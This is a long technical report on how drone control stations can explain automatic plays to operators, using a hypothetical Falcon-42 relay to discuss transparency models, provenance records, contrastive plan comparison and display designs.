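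Reliability also leaves out an important kind of mistake in plays. The software may correctly predict that Falcon-42 is about to lose contact but take the wrong drone for the relay, or take one at the wrong moment. For example, it may take a drone that was watching a hole in the fence that a guard has just reported to the operator. A test of how accurately COMPACT predicts lost contact would count this relay as a success. The operator can recognize the mistake only by comparing the need for the relay with the need to watch the hole, which requires knowing what the relay is for.

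Whether an action is routine therefore depends on how often the software gets it right and on what the action takes away from the operator's other work. A drone that returns to its patrol when a play ends does what the operator expects and becomes available for other jobs, so a notice each time would be clutter. A small detour around closed airspace is nearly as harmless if the drone still arrives on time. A relay play that takes a drone away from the fence is not routine, even if the software has started a hundred good ones, because the operator may need that drone there today.

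## What the operator needs to know about an automatic play

An operator who notices an automatic play can let it run, change it, cancel it, or investigate it before deciding. The stated reason should include any fact that could change the operator's choice. Such facts nearly always include the name of the aircraft in trouble, but rarely the wind speed at the relay position.

### From the choices to the facts

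A play should run only if something needs doing, so the operator needs to know what triggered it. For the relay, the trigger is COMPACT's prediction that Falcon-42 will lose radio contact. The operator also needs to know where the trigger came from. For example, an operator who heard this morning that engineers had moved a radio mast has good reason to doubt a range prediction, but not a report that a guard typed into the chat.

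The operator needs to know the goal as well as the trigger, because the same trigger can call for different responses. A weak link might matter because the base would lose its pictures of the boat, or only because it could lose the aircraft. If the pictures matter, Falcon-42 needs the relay. If only the aircraft matters, the operator could turn it round and leave the other drone at the fence.

The operator needs to know why the software chose this drone and this route to change the play sensibly. Suppose it took the drone from the north fence because that drone could be in position in two minutes, and one at the fuel dump would need two and a half. The operator may accept the extra 30 seconds and use the fuel dump drone instead. But if the fence drone is the only one with a suitable radio, the play would fail without it.

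Whether to cancel depends largely on what the drone was doing before. Even if the software has no record of the hole in the fence, it can show which patrol it interrupted, and the operator can supply the missing context. *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (2018), which works through a similar relay, also includes flow-on effects in the explanation. The operator needs to know what should happen next because a five-minute gap in the patrol matters much less than one that lasts until the boat goes home.

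It is worth looking further if the system could be wrong and there is time to check. According to *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020), operators need to understand a plan's main assumptions, sensitivity to changes in the world, reliance on individual actors, variety of information sources and risks. The relay depends on one program's prediction and on the assumption that the boat will keep heading out to sea. Stating that assumption would probably help more than a percentage, because the operator can check it by looking at the boat.

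The time available depends on what the operator wants to do. Suppose Falcon-42 will leave radio range in three minutes and needs 20 seconds to turn round. The operator has two minutes and 40 seconds to turn it back, but only 30 seconds to send the drone from the fuel dump if it is to arrive before the link fails. A single countdown to the loss of contact would not show the 30-second deadline. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2021) concludes that people and AI will work better together than apart only if the people can, among other things, control the system in time.

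The operator needs to know what permitted the play mainly to decide what to do afterwards. If a working agreement allowed it, cancelling this relay won't prevent the next one, so the operator may want to change the setting. If a colleague approved this particular play, the operator should probably talk to that person before cancelling it.

### The transparency model

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model with three levels of information for deciding what software should show, and applied it to the IMPACT project. They adapted the model from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

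Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For IMPACT, Chen and colleagues included the vehicles' condition, the play's goal, each vehicle's role and the basic route. An operator with this information would know that the fence drone was in good condition and on its way to relay signals for Falcon-42.

Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered and the features of the situation that helped, such as a clear line of sight. In IMPACT, these factors include each vehicle's speed, sensors, range on its remaining fuel and expected communications failures. This information lets an operator correct a plan. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, give the example of an agent that plans around three constraints and an operator who knows that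 one of them doesn't matter. For instance, the software might have rejected a closer drone because haze would block its camera's view. An operator who saw that reason could overrule the software at once, because a relay drone doesn't need a camera.

Level 3 covers the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions. For IMPACT, it includes the time needed to finish and the limits of the software's information, such as an old weather report. Chen and colleagues suggest considering ranges instead of numerical probabilities, which people often misread. "In position in two to three minutes" would be one such range.

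The levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without level 2. That is reasonable when the operator has asked for the plan and already knows the problem. It is riskier for an automatic play, because the operator may accept a plausible action and a good forecast without learning that the play depends on a doubtful range prediction.

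The model is meant to calibrate reliance, so a good display should make people trust unreliable software less. Chen and colleagues classify the possible results by whether the automation was right and what the operator did. An operator can accept a bad suggestion or reject a good one. An operator can also correctly reject a bad suggestion but replace it with another wrong choice, so knowing that the software made a mistake is not enough to fix the play. For example, the operator might rightly send the fence drone back and then choose a replacement that can't reach the relay position in time.

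### What the model leaves out

Chen and colleagues' application to IMPACT concerns an operator deciding whether to use a plan. The software may suggest a play or the operator may call one, and level 2 then gives the rationale for the software's plan. The trigger is part of the reasoning, so it could go under level 2, but the items listed there for IMPACT are capabilities, resources and constraints. A designer could provide all of these and still not tell the operator what prompted the play.

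None of the three levels includes who authorised the action. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues came closer in the 2018 paper, which concluded that the original model "may not be sufficient for complex military environments" and added information about roles, including which tasks belong to the person, the agent or both. They also made the exchange two-way, so that the person can question and correct the agent's reasoning.

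In Allied IMPACT, the operator would see from the division of tasks that the software may launch relay plays, but not necessarily who chose that setting or whether the software had applied it correctly to this play.

The model only partly covers displaced tasks. Level 2 includes "trade-offs between alternatives", where a designer could compare the patrols that different drones would have to leave, or only how quickly each drone would reach the relay position. The 2014 report also proposes a timeline that shows whether each vehicle is available in the context of all plans. This timeline would reveal the gap at the fence if the designer treated a patrol as a plan, but might hide it if patrolling drones counted as free.

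The deadline for stepping in is also missing. The operator could try to work it out from the time a play needs to reach its objectives, which Level 3 includes, but someone dealing with an intruder at the gate shouldn't have to do that calculation.

The model is a general guide, meant for designers to choose the details for each system, so these omissions don't make it wrong. But a designer who treated the IMPACT examples as a checklist would leave out some of what matters most when nobody asked for the play.

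### What planning experts wanted explained

Asking people who use planning software is one way to test a list of information needs. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* for programs that find collision-free paths for many robots or game characters. A warehouse may have thousands of robots, and even experts can struggle to see why one of them is waiting.

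The researchers first interviewed four experts for about an hour each. Three worked in industry and the fourth was a professor with strong industry links. Between them, they knew about warehouses, mining, construction, transport and computer games. The researchers used the interviews to draft a list of questions and explanations and to write three simple programs that generated explanations.

Ten experts then completed a questionnaire. They looked at animated examples, such as one robot waiting for another, and explained the behaviour in their own words. They also criticised sample explanations and suggested additions to the draft list. The researchers stopped recruiting when the answers contained no new kinds of question or explanation.

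The final list has 23 questions, 13 of them about a particular plan. People wanted to know why a robot took one path when they had expected another, why it waited so long, or why an area was congested. The other questions concerned:

- how good the plan was, such as why it wasn't optimal
- repeated behaviour, such as why one robot always went first
- the algorithm, such as why it took so long
- the design of the whole system, such as why it needed so many robots.

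This supports explaining the choice of vehicle and route, but little else on the operator's list. None of the 23 questions is about why a robot had a task at all, who had allowed it, or how much time a person had to stop it.

That is weak evidence that operators don't need these things. A path planner usually receives its destinations from elsewhere, so its users have little reason to ask it why a robot is going somewhere. The participants were experts and developers who weren't supervising a mission while they answered. Brandao and colleagues also rewrote other kinds of question as "why" questions. For example, "What should I change about the input to get behavior X" became a question about why X hadn't happened, with the necessary change as the explanation. An operator's practical question, such as how long there is to swap the drones, doesn't fit that form well.

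Some participants' comments do support a longer list. Several said that an explanation of one robot's path should also describe the effects on other robots, which is similar to asking what a relay displaces. Participants also traced congestion and other bad behaviour to a "core event", such as one robot blocking a path and delaying many others. They wanted the explanation to identify that event, which for the relay is the weakening link to Falcon-42.

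One interviewee doubted that explanations should come first where people work alongside robots, and thought it more urgent to make robots move as people expect, so that nobody needs an explanation. This works for a robot that stops to let someone pass. But a relay drone could take a natural route and still puzzle an operator who doesn't know that another aircraft has a problem.

### Causes and justifications

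The operator can check the cause of the relay, "Falcon-42's link was about to fail", against the aircraft's position and signal. The justification, "Keeping the link outranks this patrol", is a judgement about priorities, so the operator may disagree with it even when all the facts are right.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another one. Its commander may want to know whether the new goal deserved to come first, as well as which event made the robot switch. Langley and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to state the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected from each. They focused mainly on explanations given after a mission, when a commander has time for a full account, whereas an operator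 with 30 seconds to swap drones does not.

The operator needs to know both the cause of the play and its justification, because either can be wrong when the other is right. Suppose the link really is failing, but the suspicious boat turns out to be a fishing boat that comes past every morning. Keeping the pictures then no longer justifies leaving the fence. Or suppose the boat is dangerous and following it does matter more than the patrol, but COMPACT has the wrong position for the radio mast, so Falcon-42 isn't going to lose contact. An operator who knew only the cause in the first case, or only the justification in the second, could easily leave an unnecessary relay running.

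Brandao and colleagues collected some explanations based on an event whose effects had spread, and others based on one robot's higher priority. They also distinguished priorities given to the planner as part of the problem from priorities the planner imposed while solving it. This distinction matters a lot for justifying a play. If the commander has ordered the operator to keep watching the boat at all costs, "Falcon-42 has priority" describes a human decision. But if the planner simply dealt with Falcon-42 first, the priority is a detail of the algorithm, and the operator has no reason to defer to it.

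The software can request a relay and pick the closest drone without comparing the value of the link with that of the patrol. When it does, there is no justification to report, and the station should show the operator that the software didn't factor in the patrol's value. This is more useful than a vague claim that the relay is important, because it tells the operator that nobody has made the comparison yet.

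### The reason for the Falcon-42 relay

The table fills in the list for the relay, with invented details. The last column gives the part of the transparency model that covers each item.

| What the operator needs to know | Falcon-42 relay | Transparency model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and source | COMPACT predicts loss of radio contact in 3 minutes | Level 2, if the designer includes it |
| Goal | Keep receiving pictures of the boat | Level 1 |
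| Permission | Working agreement set by the previous shift | Not in the 2014 model; roles added in 2018 |
| Choice of vehicle and route | Closest drone, on the quickest safe path | Level 2 |
| Task given up | North fence patrol; the software did not weigh its value | Partly level 2 |
| What happens next | Relay in position in 2 minutes; drone returns when Falcon-42 is back in range | Level 3 |
| Certainty | Prediction assumes that the boat keeps heading out to sea | Level 3 |
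| Time to intervene | 30 seconds to send the other drone; 2 minutes 40 seconds to turn Falcon-42 back | Not included |

This is too much to put in front of a busy operator all at once. More detail can also do harm: in one experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, people did worse when a route-planning agent added the age of its information to its reason. A shorter version might read as follows (this is an illustration, not a message from Allied IMPACT):

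> On its present course, Falcon-42 will lose radio contact in 3 minutes, so the north fence drone is leaving to act as a relay. You have 30 seconds left to swap drones.

An operator could read this in several seconds. It gives the cause, the purpose, the patrol that will be disrupted and the first deadline. "On its present course" is worth including because it shows that this is a prediction and that a change of course could make the relay unnecessary. The sentence doesn't justify taking the drone, but it names the north fence, so an operator who knows about the hole there can decide which job matters more. The permission and the route details can wait until the operator asks for them.

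The message would have to change if Falcon-42 had already lost contact. In that case, Chen and colleagues recommended showing where the link failed, where the aircraft was heading, where its programming will now take it and where it will go once the link returns. The short version might then begin "Falcon-42 lost radio contact 20 seconds ago and is flying back towards the pier". An operator who read that might well send the other drone back to the fence and wait for Falcon-42 to come back into range.

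## How an operator traces an unexplained action

When the station shows no such message, the operator has to work out the reason from several displays. Suppose the north fence drone has turned out to sea without explanation. A sensible search works backwards from the drone. The operator finds its play and who called it, opens the play's details, looks for the task or alert that prompted it, and checks that alert against the map before deciding what to do. IMPACT has displays that help with most of these steps.

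### From the drone back to the alert

The first clue is the drone's colour, which matches its play's entry in the list of active plays. An operator who didn't see the drone leave could try replaying the last few minutes on the sandbox map to find out when it left. Any warning that came after that can't have caused the play.

The operator may have called the play and forgotten it, especially on a busy shift. A play list grouped by caller would let the operator check this instead of relying on memory. The groups should separate plays that the software launched on its own from plays that it prepared and the operator accepted. Otherwise, an operator could mistake a play they accepted ten minutes ago for one that nobody had approved.

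When the operator opens the play, they see its type, location and vehicle, along with symbols for its priority and the constraints that shaped the plan. From the type, "communications relay", they can infer that some vehicle has a weak link or soon will. If the details identify Falcon-42 as the aircraft that needs the relay, the operator can check it next, but if they include only the relay position, the operator has to check every vehicle out in that direction.

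The plan monitor's panel rates the quality of each active play on measures such as the vehicle's energy and its time to destination, and shows the results in colour. This works well for tracing a late arrival, but it can mislead an operator investigating a relay, because the relay and Falcon-42's own play may both have good ratings even when a vehicle is in trouble. The station shows alerts about a vehicle's status separately, as text over the display, and an operator who was reading the chat at the time may have missed them.

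The task manager may have a record of the event. In the version that Frost tested, each task's window showed how long ago the task had appeared, which of its steps were complete, and the chat message that had prompted it. The task's age helps the operator match it to a play. If the drone left 40 seconds ago, a task that appeared 30 seconds ago wasn't the reason. No chat message prompts the relay, so a designer would have to put COMPACT's alert in the window instead.

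*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* reports that Frost's participants gave the task manager 4.42 out of 5 for making clear which steps they needed to take. However, they wanted to see important details without opening each task. In the redesign, every task has its own colour, and all the plays an operator calls in response share that colour. An operator could match colours to find which task a drone is serving. The designers had not yet tested this version, and one drawback is that two plays serving the same task would look alike on the map.

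After finding the alert, the operator still needs to check it. The operator can compare Falcon-42's position and heading with the limit of radio range, if the map shows that limit, and judge whether the boat is likely to keep going. The operator should also check the rule, since somebody may have made a mistake when entering a new range limit that morning.

The operator can stop searching once one choice is clearly right. If the play's details include Falcon-42 and the operator knows about the hole in the north fence, sending the fuel dump drone instead is a good decision even if the operator hasn't checked the alert yet.

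The search is most likely to fail when the operator tries to match the play to the alert. They appear on different displays, and the operator connects them by noticing that both concern radio range and started at about the same time. This usually works, but if two aircraft are near the limit of their range, the operator may pick the wrong one, see it turn back towards the base, and cancel a relay that the other needs.

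### The provenance record

A provenance record stores these connections while the mission is running, so the operator doesn't have to guess them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records called PROV. It represents the history of a thing as a graph with three types of node:

- An *entity* is a real or hypothetical thing with some fixed features, such as a message, a belief or a plan.
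- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Checking whether a drone is about to leave radio range is an activity.
- An *agent* bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a program.

Labelled links join the nodes. An activity "used" an entity, and any entity the activity produced "was generated by" it. An entity based on an earlier one "was derived from" it. An activity "was associated with" the agent that carried it out, and an entity "was attributed to" the agent responsible for it. One agent can have "acted on behalf of" another, as the task manager does for the operator who set its working agreements. All these links point from a result towards its source, so following them leads back through the history of the play.

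IMPACT's developers wrote a separate recording service that treats the system's other programs as black boxes, because adding recording code to each program would have meant changing software from many different teams. The service subscribes to the hub, receives all the messages that pass through it and converts the relevant ones into PROV nodes and links. These messages include the vehicles' positions, their tasks, restricted zones and mission events.

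The graph for an ordinary play is small. In the developers' example, a play call generates a mission, which derives from a set of solutions that Fusion produced. The record attributes the mission to the operator and a drone, Falcon-41. Tracing this play soon leads to the operator, who presumably remembers why it was needed.

### Walking back from the relay drone

The developers also drew a graph of the Falcon-42 relay. The table below extends it to include the choice of drone, its route and the working agreement. Each row shows an entity, how it was created and what was used to create it.

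| Entity | Activity that generated it | Agent | Entities the activity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route out to sea | Planning a route | Route planner | Choice of the fence drone; map of restricted zones |
| Choice of the fence drone | Comparing available drones | Allocation agent | Relay play; drones' positions |
| Relay play | Creating the play | Task manager | Relay request; working agreement |
| Relay request | Selecting a strategy | Plan monitor | Range alert |
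| Range alert | Checking radio range | COMPACT | Falcon-42's position; range limit |
| Working agreement | Choosing the settings | Operator on the previous shift | None recorded |

The operator starts with the route, because the drone's movement needs explaining. The route planner routed the fence drone because the allocation agent had chosen it to fill the relay play. These two steps explain which drone left and where it is going.

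The path divides at the relay play. One branch leads to the relay request, then to the range alert, and then to Falcon-42's position and the range limit. This branch shows the operator what triggered the play and which facts to check. The other branch leads to the working agreement and the operator on the previous shift who set it. An operator who followed only the first branch would learn that Falcon-42 was about to lose contact, but not why the drone had left without anyone's approval.

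The software can also follow the links forwards. If an engineer discovered that COMPACT had the wrong position for a radio mast, a search forwards from that position would find every relay that depended on it. The same kind of search would find the plays that relied on a false report of hostile forces.

### What a recorder on the hub misses

The graph's accuracy depends on the messages used to build it. The link between the alert and the relay request is certain if the request includes the alert's identification number. Otherwise, the recorder has to infer the link from the timing or the drone's name. Suppose COMPACT publishes two alerts about Falcon-42 within a second of each other, one about radio range and one about closed airspace. Using only name and time, the recorder could attach the relay request to the wrong alert, and an operator would have no reason to doubt the resulting graph.

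A recorder of this kind can't capture what happens inside a program. It logs the alert that the plan monitor received and the request it sent, but not the steps between them. The plan monitor may have evaluated turning Falcon-42 round and rejected it, or it may have no strategy for turning a drone round. The graph would look the same in both cases, although the operator should be much more willing to overrule the software in the second.

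The recorder also misses rejected options unless a program publishes them. When an operator calls a play, Fusion offers several solutions, and the recorder can capture them. But if the allocation agent compares four drones for an automatic relay and publishes only the one it selects, the recording won't include the other three.

The record also doesn't include the reason for a rule. It can include a range limit of 12 kilometres, for example, but not whether an engineer measured that distance or chose a cautious round number. The operator can follow the branch to the working agreement only if the task manager publishes the setting. Otherwise, the operator can find what triggered the action but not what permitted it.

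Developers can get more detail by putting the recorder inside the software. *Automated Provenance Graphs for models@run.time* describes this for systems that adjust themselves as they run, such as the plan monitor. It introduces "activity scopes", which mark the high-level activity behind each decision and reduce the work of adding the recording code. A trial version ran in two case studies. This method could show how the plan monitor chose a relay, but each team would have to change its own program.

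Lange argues in *Autonomous decision provenance as a requirement for building trust* that the simple PROV model can reveal critical information about decisions even when the graph is coarse. The research he describes turns the graphs into explanations by adding knowledge about the subject and about how to present it. This could help explain the range limit if somebody had written down the reason for it, but it can't recover a comparison that the allocation agent made internally and didn't record.

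### Testing what a plan depends on

*Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* describes a recorder built into the SHOP3 planner. SHOP3 breaks a broad task into smaller ones until each is an action that somebody can carry out. For each step, the modified version records which earlier action made it possible, which part of the planner's model it came from and which information sources supported it. The software then converts these records into a PROV graph. Some activities in the graph may never happen, since they are only planned.

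The graph lets a person remove a source and see what still stands. For each action or belief *m*, the software works out *E(m)*, a collection of sets of assumptions. Any one set is enough to support *m*. To test what would happen without a group of items *N*, it discards every set that contains a member of *N*:

*E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}*

If nothing remains, *m* has no support without those items.

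In the relay example, *m* could be the belief that Falcon-42 is about to lose contact. Suppose COMPACT calculates the range from the aircraft's position and the mast's position, and Falcon-42 separately reports a weakening signal. Then *E(m)* contains two sets, {aircraft position, mast position} and {signal report}. An operator who distrusts the mast position can remove it, and the signal report still supports the relay. If COMPACT's calculation were the only evidence, removing the mast position would leave the belief unsupported, and the operator would have a good reason to cancel the relay.

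The software can also estimate confidence. When a belief needs several inputs together, it takes the confidence of the weakest one. When any of several inputs would do, it takes the strongest. Suppose the aircraft's position has a confidence of 0.9, the mast's position 0.3 and the signal report 0.8. COMPACT's calculation needs both positions, so it scores 0.3. Either the calculation or the signal report can support the belief, so the belief scores 0.8. The rule is crude, because two independent sources at 0.8 give no more confidence than one. Its inventors suggest Bayesian methods might also work.

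The demonstration used a plan to photograph an objective with an aircraft and a ground rover, in which the rover's part depended on a doubtful terrain map. It showed that the software can find weak points in a plan, but not that it helps a busy operator find them faster. The software didn't record where the planner's own rules came from. Its developers thought this would be fairly easy to add, because programmers usually keep such rules in a system that logs who changed what. An operator could then at least find the person to ask about a rule such as a range limit.

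### Asking for a different plan

An operator who asks why the fence drone left often wants to know why the software sent it rather than the drone at the fuel dump. The operator can't learn this from a record of the chosen plan if the planner never generated a plan that used the other drone. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, propose generating that plan. The user selects an action in the original plan, and the software lists the other actions that were possible at that point. The user picks one, the planner produces a new plan that includes it, and the user compares the two plans. The user can repeat this as often as necessary.

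The comparison may show that the user's idea leads to no workable plan, to one that is no better than the original, or to a better one. Borgo and colleagues point out that planners can't be expected to find the best plan when a problem involves times and quantities, so an expert's suggestion sometimes improves on the original.

A planner can easily follow a user's suggestion without achieving what the user wanted. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, two trucks deliver two packages to different places. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so asks for the second package to go in the first truck. If the planner starts over with only that requirement, it moves the first package to the second truck and still uses both. Requiring the loading to happen within a certain period gives the same result.

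The planner can instead keep everything up to the user's change and replan from there. In the example, this gives a plan that uses one truck and takes 104 units, so the user learns that keeping a truck in reserve adds 42 units. But this can also preserve preparations that no longer make sense. In a variation where one driver's starting point is a long walk away, the new plan includes a wait for that driver, although the other driver could drive the only truck in use. Planning the parts before and after the change separately removes the wait, but can lose the circumstances the user had in mind.

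For the relay, the operator asks for a plan that uses the fuel dump drone, and the planner works out when it would arrive. With invented numbers, the comparison might be:

| | North fence drone | Fuel dump drone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the relay position | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Time to spare before Falcon-42 loses contact | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| Time without a patrol | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

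The patrol gap is shorter at the fuel dump because a ground vehicle can take over there. If the planner compares only travel time, it picks the fence drone, which takes 2 minutes rather than 2.5. Suppose the planner also adds a penalty *w* for each minute without a patrol and picks the drone with the lower score. The fence drone then scores 2 + 15*w* and the fuel dump drone scores 2.5 + 3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 1/24, and the fuel dump drone is better at any higher value. By choosing the fence drone, the software saved half a minute of flying but lost 12 more minutes of patrol. An operator who knows about the hole in the fence can judge that trade without knowing the algorithm.

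The operator has to think of the fuel dump drone before asking about it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that finds the alternatives itself. For each objective, it looks for a plan that does better on that objective while worsening the others as little as possible. It then fills in a template that states what would improve, what would get worse, and the conclusion that the improvement doesn't justify the loss. In the paper's example of a robot crossing a building, the alternative route is five minutes shorter but adds 0.4 to the expected number of collisions.

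This would save the operator time, but the software can only search for improvements in things it measures. A planner that gives no weight to patrols wouldn't search for a plan that protects the fence. The template's conclusion would then also be false, because the planner never compared the value of the patrol with that of the half minute. The operator's own question isn't limited this way, as long as the station can show the effect on the patrol.

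Neither method automatically covers all the operator's options. The allocation agent can compare relay drones, but it receives the relay as its goal. To compare the relay with turning Falcon-42 around, the station would have to query the plan monitor, which chose the relay strategy, or a planner that could weigh the pictures of the boat against the patrol.

### Changing what the planner values

If an operator keeps rejecting the planner's choices for the same reason, changing the weights that produce them would be quicker. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested this at MIT in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Participants controlled four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, to search for targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The planner scored possible schedules on five quantities: area covered, search or loiter tasks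 assigned, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency.

Thirty students and researchers took part, in three groups. One group used a planner with fixed weights, another could choose one of the five quantities as the priority, and the last could choose any combination. A chosen quantity had a weight of 1 and the rest 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of zero unless the operator chose it. Each participant did two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one in which the instructions changed every five minutes, for example from finding new targets to tracking known ones.

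All three groups had a screen that compared the current schedule, the planner's proposal and an editable version. To find out why a task was missing, an operator could drag it into the editable version, and the planner would try to fit it in. This was in effect a way to ask a contrastive question, and the changed schedule showed the trade-offs of adding the task.

Changing the weights made no significant difference to overall mission performance, but the group that could combine priorities showed better awareness of the mission. After new intelligence arrived, they relabelled unknown targets more accurately than the fixed-weight group. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They rated their own performance and confidence highest, and the extra control didn't measurably increase their workload.

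The group limited to one priority found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when their main instruction was to find targets. But three of its members destroyed a hostile target when the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. These participants changed their priorities an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine them. Clare and colleagues think so much switching made mistakes more likely. That is plausible, but three people are too few to establish it.

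The experiment is stronger evidence for giving operators control than for using that control to explain the planner's decisions. One participant who could combine priorities still wrote that "a lot is hidden from me in the decision making". Another, who could set only one priority, didn't understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle. Operators who know the weights can see what the planner optimizes for, but a particular schedule also depends on constraints such as fuel and distance, which they may not know about.

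Better control doesn't always produce higher-scoring plans, either. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study of six people in which an interface with fixed weights produced the best plans, judged by mission time and the value of the targets. The participants preferred to adjust the weights, and some had considered risks that the official measures left out. An operator who swaps the relay drone to protect a hole in the fence would score worse on response time for the same reason.

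### During the mission and afterwards

The reported averages imply that the MIT participants who could change the weights opened the comparison screen about 30 times in each 20-minute mission. People can evidently compare plans while a mission is running. But these participants expected to make comparisons because the planner prompted them to review its proposals, whereas an Allied IMPACT operator has to interrupt another task to ask about a drone that has already left.

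That operator has only 30 seconds to send the fuel dump drone instead. Operators in Pongracic and colleagues' trials took more than twice that long on average to answer a commander's question, so tracing the full graph by hand would probably take too long. During a mission, the recorder is most useful if the software follows the links and shows the range alert beside the relay play. The software could also prepare the comparison with the next-best drone before anyone asks. Cunningham and colleagues have built a system that turns provenance records into narratives, so the operator doesn't have to read a graph.

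Once the drones have landed, a reviewer no longer has a deadline and can follow every branch, ask the engineers about the range limit and run the planner again with different drones, provided that somebody saved the information the planner was using. IMPACT's developers also wanted to train software on the graphs of successful and failed plays to predict which new plans would go wrong, and they expected to need more detailed records for that.

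The reviewer can also find out whether the relay was necessary, even though Falcon-42 never lost contact. They can follow the graph to the predicted loss of contact, then check the position reports to see where the aircraft went next. The drone from the fence was needed if Falcon-42 flew beyond the base's radio range while the relay carried its signals. If the boat turned back before reaching that limit, the fence was left unguarded unnecessarily, although the prediction may have been reasonable when COMPACT made it.

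Reviews matter most for useless relays that the operator left running. One such relay might be bad luck with a boat, but if a search of the month's records finds six that relied on the same wrong mast position, an engineer can correct that position before the next shift.

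## Ways to show the reason on the control station

An operator who has only 30 seconds to swap relay drones needs to see the reason for the play somewhere they already look. A designer can put it on the map, in an alert, in the task manager or in a spoken message. The station can also show the reason only when the operator asks, or show it before the drone leaves. All of these options take attention from other work, some much more than others.

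### A line of text beside the play

The simplest design adds the reason, in a few words, to the play's icon on the map and to its entry in the list of active plays. For the relay, it might read "Falcon-42 losing radio in 3 min". An IMPACT operator already looks at the icon to identify the play. The words stay there while the play runs, so an operator who has spent two minutes on a problem at the gate can still read them. The software must keep the time up to date.

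Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested a similar display on DroneResponse, a system for searching an area with several small drones. Their first design used a box of text that gave each drone's action, the reason for it and the changes in speed and height. They showed recordings to 26 students from a course on drone software, and 83% of them couldn't understand or check all the simultaneous events.

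Several students wanted something shorter, so the researchers put the event (for example, mist) and the drone's response ("flying lower and slower") together beside the drone on the screen. They kept a larger box for decisions where the software's confidence was lower, and added pictures from the drone's camera to it.

The researchers then tested the new design on 78 crowd workers with no drone experience and seven experts who flew drones or worked on them. Each crowd worker watched one of five 90-second videos, and the experts watched all five. The researchers paused each video after a drone had explained its behaviour and asked the viewers what was going on.

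| Video | What the drones did | Crowd workers aware of the automatic actions | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One drone tracked an object it had mistaken for a person | 87.5% | 66 |
| 2 | One drone flew lower and slower in mist | 100% | 72.5 |
| 3 | One drone reacted to mist that wasn't there while another tracked a person; short notes only | 64% (both actions) | 86 |
| 4 | The same kinds of event as in video 3, with detailed boxes | 48% (both actions) | 84.5 |
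| 5 | One drone had a mechanical failure and asked for help while another changed its path | 70% (both actions) | 74 |

Between videos 3 and 4, more people followed both drones when they had only the short notes, and six of the seven experts did too. This evidence is fairly weak because the 78 people were split across five videos, so a 16-point gap amounts to only a few people. The paper also reports that only 25% of the people who watched video 4 recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, which is hard to reconcile with 48% understanding both actions. Leaving out the detail didn't make the job feel easier.

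On average, the crowd workers could correctly report about four details, however many events they had seen. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest using no more than four in an explanation. A relay message that gave the aircraft, its problem, the time left, the drone taken and the deadline for swapping it would have five. The line on the map could leave out the deadline if the station showed it elsewhere, perhaps as a shrinking bar under the icon.

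A short line shows the operator what the software has inferred, which may be wrong. In video 1, the drone wrongly identified a person on the ground, and five of the seven experts accepted this. Crowd workers got only 23% of the details of that mission right, compared with 62.5% in video 2, where the drone was correct. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more willing to accept the software's mistakes.

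Their experiment can't establish that, because every video included an explanation. Video 1 was also harder to judge by eye, and drew 10 of the 15 complaints about recognising objects in the camera pictures. The results do show that people often miss a mistake when a neat explanation of it is on the screen. The message "Falcon-42 losing radio in 3 min" would look the same whether COMPACT had the radio mast's position right or wrong.

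### When reading reasons saves time

Suppose the software starts 30 plays an hour, and an operator needs 4 seconds to read a reason or 45 seconds to trace a play that has none. These are assumed figures. Reading all the reasons takes 30 × 4 = 120 seconds an hour. If the operator would otherwise trace a share *p* of the plays, the tracing takes 30 × 45 × *p* = 1,350*p* seconds. Showing the reasons saves time when

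*p* > 120/1,350 = 4/45, or about 9%.

Reading the reason for every play takes two minutes an hour, about as long as tracing three plays. An operator who would have traced six plays, which takes four and a half minutes, saves two and a half minutes. An operator who would have traced only one loses 75 seconds. The break-even share of plays is the same on a quiet shift, because reading time and tracing time both scale with the number of plays.

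The calculation assumes that operators don't need to trace a play once they have read its reason. If an operator reads "Falcon-42 losing radio" and still traces the play to check the mast position, reading the reason has added 4 seconds to the search. Showing reasons then saves time overall only if it makes tracing unnecessary for more than 9% of all plays.

The calculation also assumes that the operator reads every reason. With text beside an icon, the operator can instead skip the reasons for the 24 plays that look fine and spend 4 seconds on each of the six that don't. Used this way, the text saves time from the first play. Alerts and speech are harder to skip, so they have to be more useful. The calculation leaves out any better decisions that result from seeing the reason. For a hole in the fence, a better decision could matter more than a few minutes.

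### Text and sound alerts

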